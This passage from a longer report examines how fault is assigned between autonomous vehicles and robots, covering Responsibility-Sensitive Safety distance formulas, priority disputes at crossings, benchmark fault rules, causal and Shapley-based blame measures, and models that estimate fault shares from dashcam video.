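If two cars are traveling at 15 meters per second (54 km/h), with *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 m/s², and the response time is half a second, the rear car covers 7.75 m before braking and reaches 16 m/s. It then needs 16²/8 = 32 m to stop. The front car stops in 15²/16, or about 14.1 m, so the gap must be at least 25.7 m.

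| Response time | Rear car before braking | Rear car while braking | Front car | Required gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 4.6 m | 30.4 m | 14.1 m | 20.9 m |
| 0.5 s | 7.8 m | 32.0 m | 14.1 m | 25.7 m |
| 1.0 s | 16.0 m | 36.1 m | 14.1 m | 38.1 m |

Hasuo gives the settings in the top row as an example from earlier work. A car that keeps following at 30 m is not at fault if the response time is set to half a second. If the response time is set to one second, the same car is in a dangerous situation and breaches the rules unless it brakes.

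The cars' actual abilities matter too. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², a rear car that reacts in half a second stops with about 4 m to spare, even in the worst case, while one that takes a full second hits the front car at about 8 m/s. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would let the settings differ between robotic and human drivers, and argue that regulation should fix them because they determine what each driver may assume about others. More cautious settings cover more emergencies but slow traffic. Setting no limit on how hard the front car may brake means treating every moving car as if it stood still, which raises the gap required for a half-second reaction time to 39.8 m.

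Existing law offers some guidance on following distance. German law requires a "sufficient distance," and a German rule of thumb is half the speedometer reading in meters, as Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) report in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*. At 54 km/h that is 27 m, slightly more than RSS requires for a response time of half a second and much less than it requires for one second.

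The formula also settles a question Koopman raised about robotaxis that brake for no reason. Under RSS, a front car that brakes no harder than *B* has complied, and the car that hits it from behind is responsible, no matter how often the front car brakes for obstacles that don't exist.

### Who has priority, and who decides

At a crossing, RSS takes as given which route has priority. The distance is safe as long as the car without priority can still stop before entering the other's path. Once the distance is unsafe, that car must brake, and the car with priority may drive normally.

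A car with priority must still take evasive action if the other car fails to brake, provided it can do so without breaking its duties to anyone else. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car stuck in an intersection after its light has turned red. A car approaching on green from far enough away must stop for it. A driver with a green light must also brake for a pedestrian who steps out at a safe distance, but is not responsible for hitting one who steps out too close. At the unmarked crossing, B would have to stop if it had two or three seconds' warning, but not if it had one. A jury applying ordinary negligence law would probably reach much the same conclusion.

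RSS has no procedure for deciding which car has priority when their software disagrees. Suppose A's software gives priority to A because A will arrive first, and B's gives it to B because the statute does. Both approach at 15 m/s with the half-second settings. Each predicts that the other will start braking by the time it is about 32 m from the crossing. A hard stop takes 14 m, so each then has about 1.2 seconds to detect that the other is still coming and start braking hard. If both do, they stop and face a standoff. If neither does, both are responsible regardless of which had priority, because one should have yielded and the other should have taken evasive action. RSS does not divide the loss between them, so that requires a method that calculates each agent's share.

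The priority label matters most when there is no time for evasive action, for example because parked vans hide the cars from each other. RSS lets a car approaching a blind corner assume that hidden traffic is moving at a reasonable speed, which is lower for traffic without priority. If A and B each believe they have priority, each may approach faster because it expects the other to be slow. If they crash, under RSS the car without priority would be responsible, but an investigator would have to determine which car that was by some other means.

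When a car cannot predict another car's route, the paper requires it to satisfy the rules for every possible route. Applying the same requirement when priority is unknown would make both cars brake. This would prevent the crash but would not settle which car should go next.

The narrow street in Austin is a clearer case of the same problem. When two cars drive toward each other in one lane, RSS requires both to brake to a stop, and the one going the wrong way to brake harder. While they remain too close, each may then stay put or reverse, but neither may move forward. With the half-second settings, two stationary cars are too close when they are less than 0.75 m apart. Because no rule requires either car to reverse, two robotaxis could stay nose to nose indefinitely while fully complying with RSS, and the proof that compliant cars never crash would still hold.

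### What logicians found in the rules

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, found a similar gap in the third principle when they translated RSS into deontic logic, a formal language for obligations and permissions. If right of way may only be given and never taken, traffic can come to a standstill because nobody has to give it. They therefore added a duty for the cars as a group to let someone go, without specifying who. The three taxis on the Austin street had a collective duty of this kind to clear it, but an investigator could not assign fault from that duty without a further rule naming the car that should have backed up.

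Their first attempt at the principle also had an absurd result, because it obliged a car sliding into a crossing on a wet road, unable to stop, to make everyone else give it right of way. They fixed this by separating who has been granted priority from who proceeds. They left out the principles on limited visibility and avoiding crashes as too vague to formalize.

A more serious objection concerns crashes between other vehicles. RSS treats each vehicle around a car separately, and the car has no duty to account for how two of them might collide. This makes the calculations fast and keeps the duties from contradicting each other. But a driver who brakes repeatedly may force the car behind to do the same, until a third car hits the second. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show that, in their logic, failing to refrain from facilitating such a crash is equivalent to bringing it about, so RSS in effect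 permits it. The Waymo that stopped on a freeway would be hard to fault under RSS, since the SUV and the pickup truck hit each other.

RSS can also fault a car for departing from its proper response even when doing so benefits other road users, an objection raised in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025). For example, a car might brake a little less than required so that a truck behind it has room to stop.

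In *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018) rewrote the rules for a straight road precisely enough for a computer to check, and found several inconsistencies. The original distance formula assumed that every car always knows the others' exact speeds, but real sensors report them late. In one borderline case, the rules didn't define when a situation becomes dangerous, which the proper response depends on. The original proofs had been done by hand, and Roohi and colleagues knew of no automatic tool that could express the problems they posed. Some of those problems concern liveness, which roughly means that traffic keeps moving as well as staying safe. Two cars stopped forever on a narrow street would violate liveness even though they are safe.

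### Shared assumptions and encoded traffic law

A formula like this only helps if companies make compatible assumptions about each other. In 2022, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also writes technical standards, published IEEE 2846 for this purpose. The standard requires developers who build safety models to consider a minimum set of assumptions about what other road users might reasonably be expected to do. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) gives the example of whether a driver should expect a pedestrian to jump sideways into the road at any moment.

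IEEE is still developing the standard. According to its *ADS Behavioral Safety Status Report* (2026), an amendment covers additional scenarios and road users, and a companion document, IEEE 3321, gives advice on applying the assumptions. The working group planned to consider new projects at a workshop in July 2026.

IEEE 2846 guides vehicle design and does not assign blame after a crash. It could still affect fault, because a court can treat an industry standard as evidence of what a careful developer would foresee. If the standard included an assumption that another car may claim priority wherever custom and statute conflict, neither A's developer nor B's could easily argue that the other's reading of the rules was unforeseeable.

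Other researchers have tried to encode traffic law. Many use temporal logic, which expresses rules about the order and timing of events, such as a requirement to stop before the intersection if the light is red. In their survey, Manas and colleagues describe a German project that began with highways and moved on to right of way at urban intersections. Its engineers worked with legal experts and used court decisions to assign numbers to vague terms. Another group took its thresholds from recordings of human driving, analyzing hundreds of lane changes to find how far a car can move sideways before it interferes with others. Using recordings is sensible when people broadly agree, but it makes local custom the standard. A company that used recordings from one city could end up with a different rule from a company that used a statute.

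Exceptions have to be specified separately from the basic rules. Manas and colleagues describe a system with a basic rule against crossing a solid line and an exception for cautiously passing a stalled vehicle. If a car crosses the line, the system records whether the exception applied, which would help an investigator tell a justified violation from a careless one. Another approach, the rulebook, ranks rules to determine which ones the software should break when it cannot obey them all. In the survey's example, avoiding harm to pedestrians comes first, followed by traffic law and then customs such as taking turns at a merge.

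That ranking would settle the crossing case in B's favor if both companies adopted it, because the statute would outrank first come, first served. It would not help with a vague statute, or on a street where no rule determines who should reverse. Even at a four-way stop, a car that never edges forward might wait forever because people expect some assertiveness, but edging out too early can be a violation. Manas and colleagues leave open whether a car should break a minor rule to show its intent. They add that most projects encode only part of the traffic code, and that keeping a full code up to date for even one jurisdiction would be daunting.

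*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts RSS to driving functions that run on computers outside the car. Network delay would presumably count toward the response time, and in the example above each extra tenth of a second adds about 2.5 m to the required gap. *MakSafe* (2026), a framework for checking road safety rules, checks each path a car could take separately. In its example, a car moving at 5 m/s can safely enter the left lane behind a vehicle moving at the same speed, but entering the right lane behind one moving at 2 m/s breaks a time-to-collision rule unless the car slows down. Checking each option separately suits disputes over priority because going and waiting may have different results.

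### Fault as a table lookup

The simplest formulas for fault are in the simulators that researchers use to compare driving software. The simulators have to score thousands of crashes automatically, and they do so mostly from the geometry of the contact. An influential formula comes from nuPlan, a benchmark built on recorded driving and described in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024). Later formulas adapt it, including those in *V-Max* (2025), *nuReasoning* (2026) and BehaviorBench, which Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*. The table shows when the car being scored is at fault under each formula.

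| Situation at contact | nuPlan | V-Max | nuReasoning | BehaviorBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored car is stationary | No | No | No | No |
| Other vehicle is stationary | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scored car hits a vehicle ahead | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Another vehicle hits it from behind | No | No | No | Only if changing lanes |
| Side contact | Only if changing lanes | Only if in several lanes | Only if in several lanes or off the drivable area | Only if changing lanes |

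*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) uses an even shorter test, taken from NAVSIM, a related benchmark. Under this test, a car is at fault if the other vehicle is in front of it and the car's velocity points toward that vehicle.

These tests are reasonable for their purpose. In some simulations, the surrounding traffic replays a recording and cannot react, so it would be unfair to penalize a car when a recorded vehicle hits it from behind. The scores also describe one car at a time and were not meant to divide a loss between two companies.

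BehaviorBench's rules are cruder definitions of fault than RSS. A rule that the rear car is always responsible was considered for RSS and rejected, because the car in front might roll backward down a hill. Under BehaviorBench's rules, a car creeping uphill behind it would be at fault, since the other vehicle is ahead and the gap is closing. A stationary car is never at fault, so a robotaxi that stopped in a freeway lane could not be at fault if other vehicles hit it. If two cars creep into each other on a one-lane street, both are at fault, but if one stops just before contact, only the other is.

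None of the tests in the table considers who had priority. BehaviorBench does not yet include traffic lights or stop signs at all. It counts another vehicle as ahead if it lies within a 60-degree cone in front of the scored car, and as behind if it lies in a 30-degree sector at the rear. Anything else is side contact. To see what this does to an unclear case, suppose A and B meet at the unmarked crossing, each going straight at 10 m/s. Both are 5 m long and 2 m wide. (The figures are invented. The cone is taken as 30 degrees to each side of the car's heading, measured between the cars' centers.)

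| Which car reaches the other's path first? | A at fault? | B at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| A, by 0.2 seconds | No | Yes |
| Neither | No | No |
| B, by 0.2 seconds | Yes | No |

In the top row, B's front hits A's side, so B is at fault even though the statute may have given it priority. In the bottom row, the cars' roles are reversed. When they arrive together, their front corners meet at 45 degrees. The test classifies each car as beside the other, so neither is at fault. A difference of 0.2 seconds, or 2 m of travel, changes who is at fault, although both programs interpret the rule as before. With these figures, the test faults the later car only if it trails by roughly 0.15 to 0.55 seconds. If it trails by less, or by slightly more, the cars still collide, but the contact counts as side-on and neither is at fault. The test never faults the car that arrives first, so whenever it assigns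 fault, the result matches first come, first served, the custom that A relied on and B disputed.

The result can also depend on how often the simulator checks for contact. Driving software often plans its position only twice a second, and a car moving at 10 m/s travels 5 m between those points. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026), a test of how driving software reacts to sudden hazards, therefore fills in the path between the points and checks it 100 times a second to avoid missing or misclassifying contacts. This would identify more reliably which car arrived first, but it would not determine which car should have waited.

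## How can each agent's share be calculated after a collision?

RSS can identify a car that broke a rule, but it doesn't divide shared responsibility into percentages. Most researchers who try to calculate percentages begin with causation. Under the law's usual test, the but-for test, conduct is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. This test cannot rank A and B at the unmarked crossing, since either could have prevented the crash.

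The but-for test fails when either of two causes would have been enough. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) gives the example of a forest fire in which lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned the forest. The forest would still have burned without the match or without the lightning, so the test implies that neither caused the fire. Similarly, if two robotaxis backed into a delivery robot from opposite sides at the same moment, each hard enough to wreck it, each company could argue that its car wasn't the cause because the other would have wrecked the robot anyway.

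### Necessary parts of a sufficient set

In 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright developed a test that avoids this result. It asks whether a condition was a *necessary element of a sufficient set*, or NESS. A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that were all present and together enough to produce the harm, and the set would not be enough without it. A match, dry wood and oxygen are enough for a fire, but dry wood and oxygen alone are not, so the match is a cause. The lightning is also a cause by the same reasoning.

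Suppose a warehouse aisle jams whenever two or more robots enter it, and three enter. Removing any one robot would leave the aisle jammed, so none of them is a cause under the but-for test. Robots 1 and 2 together are enough for a jam, but robot 2 alone is not, so robot 1 is a cause under NESS. The same argument shows that the other two are also causes.

NESS determines only whether an agent was a cause. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define a *degree of responsibility* equal to 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this agent. In the aisle, the jam would have depended on robot 1 if one other robot had stayed out, so *N* is 1 and each robot's degree of responsibility is 1/2. Chockler and Halpern use the example of an election. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other votes would have to change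 before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes was decisive, so each of those voters has a degree of 1.

These numbers are not shares of a whole, since they add up to 1.5 for the robots and 6 for the voters in the close election. At the unmarked crossing, A and B each score 1, so scaling the scores to add up to 100 percent would give each car 50 percent, however differently the two behaved.

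Chockler and Halpern's *degree of blame* can distinguish between the two cars because it takes account of what each agent knew. It averages an agent's degree of responsibility over the situations the agent thought possible. Halpern gives the example of a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, though none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. He adds that in law, what an agent should have known may matter more than what it did know.

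At the crossing, A estimated a one-in-ten chance that B would go, so A's degree of blame for going is 0.1. If A should have known that people dispute priority there and that the real chance was one in four, A's blame rises to 0.25. If B's developer had better local data and should have estimated a one-in-two chance that A would go, B's degree of blame is 0.5. B then bears twice as much blame as A, although the causal facts haven't changed.

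All of these results depend on how the investigator models the crash. A model whose only variables are "A goes" and "B goes" cannot count B's speed as a cause. Halpern considers this dependence an advantage because people can then argue about which model better describes the events. That seems right for disputes about facts, but the two sides at the crossing may agree on every fact and still disagree about fault.

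### Shares at a snowy junction

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) calculates shares that do add up. In its example, a westbound and a northbound automated vehicle approach an uncontrolled junction in snow. Each can brake, and if neither does, they crash. Braking fails to stop the westbound vehicle 20 percent of the time and the northbound one 60 percent of the time. If both brake, they crash only when both fail to stop, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

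If neither vehicle brakes, each one's share can be calculated with the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It divides a total among participants by adding them one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each contributes. Here the calculation starts with both vehicles braking and switches them, one at a time, to not braking.

| Order of switching to not braking | Westbound adds | Northbound adds |
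|---|---|---|
| Westbound, then northbound | 0.48 (from 0.12 to 0.60) | 0.40 (from 0.60 to 1) |
| Northbound, then westbound | 0.80 (from 0.20 to 1) | 0.08 (from 0.12 to 0.20) |
| **Average** | **0.64** | **0.24** |

The shares add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is the chance of a crash even if both vehicles had braked, and it is not assigned to either one. Dividing an actual loss requires scaling the shares to total 100 percent, which puts about 73 percent on the westbound vehicle and 27 percent on the northbound one.

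The westbound vehicle bears more of the fault because its braking would have been more likely to prevent the crash. By braking while the other kept going, the westbound vehicle could have prevented the crash 80 percent of the time, and the northbound vehicle only 40 percent. This matches a common intuition that people deserve more blame for a harm they could easily have prevented. It also resembles the old doctrine of last clear chance.

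The result is less appealing if the northbound vehicle's poor braking resulted from carelessness. Suppose its owner had put off replacing worn tires, and new ones would have cut its failure rate to 20 percent. With new tires, each vehicle's share would have been 0.48, so the worn tires halve the northbound vehicle's share to 0.24. The calculation starts when the vehicles reach the junction and treats everything before that as given. Koopman's objection to Waymo's account of the Santa Monica crash applies here too, since a careful operator would have replaced the tires or approached more slowly.

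The measure also depends on how much each vehicle's conduct raised the risk of a crash, not on whether one happened. If both vehicles brake, skid and collide anyway, both shares are zero. If only the westbound vehicle brakes but fails to stop, the northbound vehicle's share is only 0.08, because its failure to brake raised the chance of a crash from 0.12 to 0.20. As the only vehicle with a share, it would still bear the whole loss after scaling.

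Mu and Najib subtract a penalty for responsibility from each vehicle's payoff, so that a vehicle can consider future blame when deciding whether to brake. The idea is useful, but their worked example is unreliable because its formula puts the chance of a crash at zero, instead of one, when neither vehicle brakes.

### Properties that cannot all hold

Mu and Najib prove that their shares add up to the avoidable part of the risk, that agents who contribute equally get equal shares, and that an agent who makes no difference gets nothing. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, ask for more. They study teams that pursue a common goal, and define the total to divide as the gap between the team's result and the best result it could have achieved. Among the properties they want are these:

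- **Validity:** the blame never adds up to more than the gap.
- **Efficiency:** the blame adds up to exactly the gap.
- **Symmetry:** agents who contribute equally to the gap get equal blame.
- **Invariance:** an agent who contributes nothing gets none.
- **Performance monotonicity:** if an agent changes its behavior and the team does at least as well, with everyone else acting as before, its blame does not rise.

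The last property matters because a company that lost money by improving its software would have a reason not to improve it. The three researchers prove that no method can satisfy this property along with efficiency, symmetry and invariance.

In an invented example, two warehouse robots meet in an aisle where the convention is to keep right. If both keep right, they pass and the team earns 10. If both keep left, they also pass, but they disrupt the traffic behind them and the team earns only 2. If they choose differently, they block each other and the team earns nothing. Robot B wrongly keeps left.

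If robot A keeps right, the team earns 0 and falls 10 short. The Shapley value assigns 1 of the 10 points of blame to A, which could have earned the team 2 by moving over, and 9 to B. If A moves left to let B through, the team earns 2 and falls 8 short. The robots are now in the same situation, so each gets 4. A's blame rises from 1 to 4 even though it improved the result by adapting to B's mistake.

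If passing on the left earned nothing, no method could avoid the conflict. While A kept right, it could not have improved anything, so invariance would require its blame to be 0. Once A moved left, efficiency and symmetry would require each agent's blame to be 5. The team's result would be the same in both cases, so performance monotonicity would rule out the increase in A's blame from 0 to 5.

Another method, *marginal contribution*, assigns each agent blame for what it could have gained by changing only its own behavior. When both robots keep left, neither could do better alone, so neither is blamed even though the team fell 8 short. When either of two agents could have fixed the whole problem, both are blamed in full. The Banzhaf index resembles the Shapley value but weights every group of agents equally, and with more than two agents it can also assign too much blame in total. Triantafyllou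 and colleagues propose a compromise, *average participation*, which splits the improvement each possible group could have made equally among the members who contribute to it. This method never assigns too much blame, but it leaves part of the gap unassigned.

| Method | Valid? | Efficient? | Symmetric? | Invariant? | Performance-monotonic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
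| Shapley value | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Banzhaf index | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Average participation | Yes | Weaker version | Yes | Yes | Weaker version |

The researchers also tested the methods in a simulation where two programs steered one figure across a grid with hazardous squares. One program chose the moves, and the other could override them for a small penalty. The overriding program had learned from a model of its partner's behavior, and the researchers varied the model's accuracy. The team did best when the model was correct. Marginal contribution and average participation also assigned the overriding program the least blame in that case. The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index could assign it less blame when the model was wrong than when it was correct.

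That is a serious drawback when right-of-way rules are ambiguous, because safety then depends on anticipating how the other agent reads the rule. A company that trained its cars to accommodate another fleet's odd habits could receive a larger Shapley share than one that kept to its own reading. The finding comes from a cooperative team, and rival robotaxi companies do not share a goal, but the same arithmetic applies to any outcome that both sides want to avoid.

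In a second simulation, the group succeeded only if enough of its four agents chose the right action, and all four chose the wrong one. When at least two agents had to change their action for the group to succeed, marginal contribution assigned no blame. The Shapley value divided the whole gap among the agents regardless of how many had to change. Triantafyllou and colleagues conclude that there is no single best method.

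### Blaming the driver who broke no law

All these methods judge conduct by its effect on the outcome, and Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that this can produce strange results. In their example, one driver heads north and another heads east, both below the speed limit. The eastbound driver runs a stop sign but could not have done anything to avoid the crash. The northbound driver would probably have avoided it by speeding. An outcome-based measure therefore puts more blame on the northbound driver, even though only the eastbound driver broke the law. A rule-based approach would blame the eastbound driver more, but it could also be too rigid, since avoiding a crash may matter more than obeying the speed limit. Triantafyllou and colleagues want outcome-based measures to complement rule-based ones.

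Mu and Najib's junction has the same problem. The westbound vehicle comes from the northbound one's right, so at an ordinary unmarked crossing in Texas it would have priority if the two were dangerously close. It still gets the larger share. The calculation doesn't include priority, because it compares what happened with what would have happened if both vehicles had braked.

### Counting the moves an agent takes away

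Another approach measures how much one agent restricts another, whether or not they collide. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* calls this feasible action-space reduction, or FeAR. A move counts as feasible if it leads to no collision within a short period. Let *M*₀ be the range of feasible moves B would have had if A had followed its baseline conduct, and *M*₁ the range B actually had. A's score for its effect on B is

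(*M*₀ − *M*₁) / *M*₀.

A score of 1 means agent A left agent B no safe move, 0 means A made no difference compared with its baseline, and a negative score means A gave B extra room. To calculate the score, a program divides B's possible accelerations into small ranges of strength and direction, simulates each range, and keeps those that avoid a collision.

In one example, a robot cuts across a pedestrian's path and the pedestrian slows down. The robot removes 30 percent of the pedestrian's feasible moves and scores 0.3. The pedestrian increases the robot's feasible moves by 10 percent and scores −0.1. Speeding up can restrict others less than slowing down. When two agents' paths cross, one agent can score −0.2 by speeding up and clearing the way, or 0.1 by slowing down and blocking it.

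The measure also assigns responsibility separately for each vehicle's damage. In a simulated rear-end collision, the rear agent speeds up while the front one brakes lightly. The rear agent bears 0.8 of the responsibility for its own damage and the front agent bears 0.2, but they are equally responsible for the front agent's damage. If each had $10,000 of damage, dividing the losses this way would cost the rear agent $13,000 and the front one $7,000. A court using comparative negligence would normally apply the same percentages of fault to both claims.

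FeAR has the same weakness as the but-for test. If two agents accelerate toward a third standing between them, the third has no safe move left. Yet both accelerating agents score zero, because if either had followed its baseline, the other would still have hit the third.

When two agents block the same moves, replacing one agent's action at a time can miss their effect. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (George, Guenov and colleagues, 2026) fixes this by replacing a whole group's actions with their baselines at once. In its simplified grid world, each agent can stay put or move one to four cells in any of four directions. In one example, a robot crosses a path used by seven pedestrians. The robot and one pedestrian both block the same two moves of another pedestrian. Replacing only one of their actions frees neither move, because the other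 agent still blocks both, but replacing both actions frees both moves. The robot restricts three of the pedestrians by the individual measure and all seven by the group measure.

Their method then ranks the agents responsible for restricting each affected agent. Agents that restrict it alone, or in the smallest groups that do so, rank first, followed by those whose effect depends on the agents already ranked. The ranking alone doesn't divide a loss, so George and colleagues suggest using Shapley values, which requires comparing 2ᵏ combinations for *k* agents. That is manageable for the eight agents in their example, but 30 robots would require about a billion combinations. In simulated crossings, group effects were strongest when every agent pushed through aggressively, and they faded as the agents got farther apart. The simulated agents did not learn or react to each other, so the results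 may not carry over to real traffic.

### The baseline decides the score

An agent that follows its baseline gets a FeAR score of zero by definition, so whoever chooses the baseline largely decides who is responsible. George and colleagues' group study assumes that every agent should have stayed put. This is convenient for pedestrians on a grid, but on a freeway it would give a score of zero to a car that stopped in its lane.

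The individual measure can use other baselines, and the paper tests three. In the test, one agent walks toward two others, who split up to let it pass, one of them swerving right. If the norm is for everyone to hold their course, the swerve gives the oncoming agent extra room, so the score is negative (courteous). If the norm is to split up, the score is zero (neutral). If the norm is for everyone to move left, the swerve blocks the oncoming agent, so the score is positive (aggressive). The paper suggests that traffic rules, models of pedestrian behavior or RSS could supply baselines, but leaves choosing an acceptable one as an open problem.

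Suppose the Waymo on the narrow street in Austin had stood still. If it should have reversed, it would get a positive score, because standing still would have blocked the Zoox's way through. If it should have stood still, it would score zero. FeAR can calculate the score under either assumption, but it can't determine which move the Waymo should have made.

The junction in the snow shows how much this can matter. The table below reworks Mu and Najib's numbers under different assumptions about who should have braked. These calculations are illustrative and do not come from their paper. In every row, neither vehicle brakes. Where one vehicle has priority, its baseline is to keep going and the other's is to brake.

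| Baseline | Chance of a crash at the baseline | Westbound share | Northbound share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both should brake | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Westbound has priority | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Northbound has priority | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Equal weight on the last two readings | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

If the westbound vehicle has priority, it acted as it should have, and the northbound vehicle raised the chance of a crash from 0.60 to 1. If the northbound vehicle has priority, the westbound one raised it from 0.20 to 1. If the northbound vehicle arrived slightly earlier, it could have priority under the custom of first come, first served, while the westbound vehicle could have priority under the statute. The vehicles, the snow and the decisions are the same in every row, but either vehicle can end up with all the blame.

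A court might treat the two readings less evenly than the table does, because courts usually ask whether a breach more likely than not caused the harm. If the northbound vehicle should have braked, its owner could argue that the breach made no difference, because the brakes would probably have failed anyway, and could then pay nothing. If the westbound vehicle should have braked, its owner could owe the full loss, because that vehicle would probably have stopped.

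### Should the readings be averaged?

Averaging has some appeal when an investigator cannot decide which reading is right. It avoids putting the whole loss on one company because of a slight preference for one reading, and it resembles Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, which is also an average over possibilities. It also rewards caution, since a vehicle that had braked would have added nothing to the risk under either reading. Two insurers who expected hundreds of such crashes could sensibly agree to average instead of arguing about each one.

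Averaging is harder to defend as a finding of fault, because inspecting the cars cannot show which reading of an ambiguous norm is correct, and there may be no correct reading until a court or legislature chooses one. The marksmen in Halpern's example, by contrast, are uncertain about who fired the live bullets, a fact that an inspection of the rifles would settle. Averaging also guarantees that a vehicle is assigned fault for conduct that was proper under one of the readings.

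Choosing how much weight to give each reading is also difficult. Equal weights assign the westbound vehicle twice as much fault as the northbound one, but the northbound vehicle gets the larger share if the investigator is more than two-thirds confident that the westbound one had priority. There is no agreed way to measure that confidence. The order of the arithmetic also matters. With equal weights, averaging the shares and then scaling them to total 100 percent gives 67 percent to the westbound vehicle and 33 percent to the northbound one. Scaling them first puts 100 percent on one vehicle under each reading, so the average is 50/50. On a $100,000 loss, this choice moves almost $17,000 from one company to the other.

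Triantafyllou and colleagues take a more protective approach to uncertainty, in which an agent should not get more blame just because the investigator lacks information. They call this property *Blackstone consistency*, after the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. To satisfy it, their method gives each agent the lowest blame that fits any plausible account of how the agents behave. They apply the method to uncertainty about behavior, not norms. If an investigator extended it to norms, both vehicles at the junction would get zero blame, because each is blameless under one reading of the rules. That would protect the innocent, but Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that too little blame can encourage bad conduct.

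It is probably better to set each agent's baseline by whether it should have foreseen the other's reading of the rule. If both should have, the baseline is that both brake, which again gives shares of 0.64 and 0.24, without averaging. If only one developer had reason to know of the dispute, only its vehicle is expected to brake. This still requires a judgment about foresight, but courts are used to making those.

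### Estimating percentages from video

Another approach skips the causal model and trains software to predict percentages of fault from footage. Tamura and Shin (2026), in *Responsibility Distribution Estimation in Ego-View Accident Videos with Multimodal Large Language Models*, used dashcam videos from an existing collection, MM-AU. It included written descriptions of each accident, its causes and how someone might have prevented it, but no percentages, so a language model estimated them from the text and eight frames of each video. Tamura and Shin then trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to reproduce those percentages from the same text and ten frames, and compared it with OpenAI's since-superseded GPT-5, which had no special training.

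| | Trained small model | GPT-5, untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly matched the label | 79.1% | 38.5% |
| Within 10 percentage points | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| Correct about who was mainly responsible | 96.7% | 89.0% |
| Average error, in percentage points | 4.9 | 12.1 |

The percentages all fit a test set of 91 videos. If that was the size, the trained model named the wrong main party three times and GPT-5 ten times.

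These figures measure agreement with another language model, not with a court or an insurer. Tamura and Shin say that the labels are not legal ground truth. An exact match is also less impressive than it sounds, because a model trained on thousands of similar judgments can learn which round numbers the labeler favors. If the labeler blamed motorcyclists too much, the trained model would probably copy that bias and score well for it.

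It is also unclear how much the models learned from the video. When Tamura and Shin removed the frames, the trained model's average error rose to 35.1 points, and they conclude that the frames contain information that the text does not. But in that test they also removed the notes on causes and prevention, leaving only the description of the scene, so some of the increase may come from the missing notes.

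The models had no measurements of speed, braking or reaction time, which robotaxis record and which matter most in a case like the unmarked crossing. They also handled only two parties per crash and left out local traffic law. Tamura and Shin say nobody should use the system for automated legal or insurance decisions, but it could help investigators sort through evidence.

Other datasets tie their labels more closely to law. In *CADD*, Shen and Wu (2025) collected 792 real dashcam videos from China for judging liability under specific traffic statutes, which they present as the first benchmark of its kind. A model must link what a driver did to the rule the driver broke. An investigator can check this link more easily than a 60/40 split given without reasons, though a statute alone does not supply the percentage.

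*Interpretable Traffic Responsibility from Dashcam Video via Legal Multi Agent Reasoning* (2026) introduces a similar collection of about 1,000 videos. It defines a fixed list of common responsibility patterns and links each to the relevant Chinese statutes. One test checks whether the pattern a model chose is linked to at least one of the correct pattern's central statutes. A language model drafted the candidate labels here too.

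*AITP* (2026) relies more on people. Three trained annotators independently judged each of 6,254 videos, some of which showed no accident, and settled disagreements with certified traffic safety specialists. They chose between coarse categories instead of assigning percentages. One party is mainly responsible if it bears more than 70 percent of the fault, and two are equally responsible if each bears roughly 50 to 60 percent, so a 65/35 split fits neither definition.

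None of these datasets is well suited to unclear rules. The list of responsibility patterns covers common cases that a viewer can clearly identify from video, which leaves out crashes where people disagree about the rule. In *AITP*, the annotators' disagreements could have shown where competent people read the rules differently, but the final label records only the answer they settled on. A dataset that kept each annotator's answer could train a model to report that a crash is disputed and how opinions split, instead of giving a single percentage.

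## How do robot fleets, drones and satellites settle who goes first?

Every method of dividing blame into percentages needs a baseline, and A and B had not agreed on one at the unmarked crossing. Warehouse robots usually have one, because a central computer controls where each robot may go. If one company owns the robots and the computer, a collision is an engineering fault that the company has to find and fix. If the machines belong to different companies, the companies may dispute who was to blame and who should pay.

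### One owner, one traffic manager

The British online supermarket Ocado runs a warehouse in Erith, London, where robots drive on rails above a grid of storage bins. Ingenia's *Hives of activity*, published in 2020, describes more than 1,700 robots on each of two grids, passing each other with less than 10 millimeters to spare. A central system communicates with each robot ten times a second and clears it to move to a particular location, so the robots don't have to dodge one another. When a robot leaves a square, it reports that the square is free. According to Ingenia, this prevents collisions even if a robot breaks down, presumably because a stalled robot never gives up its square.

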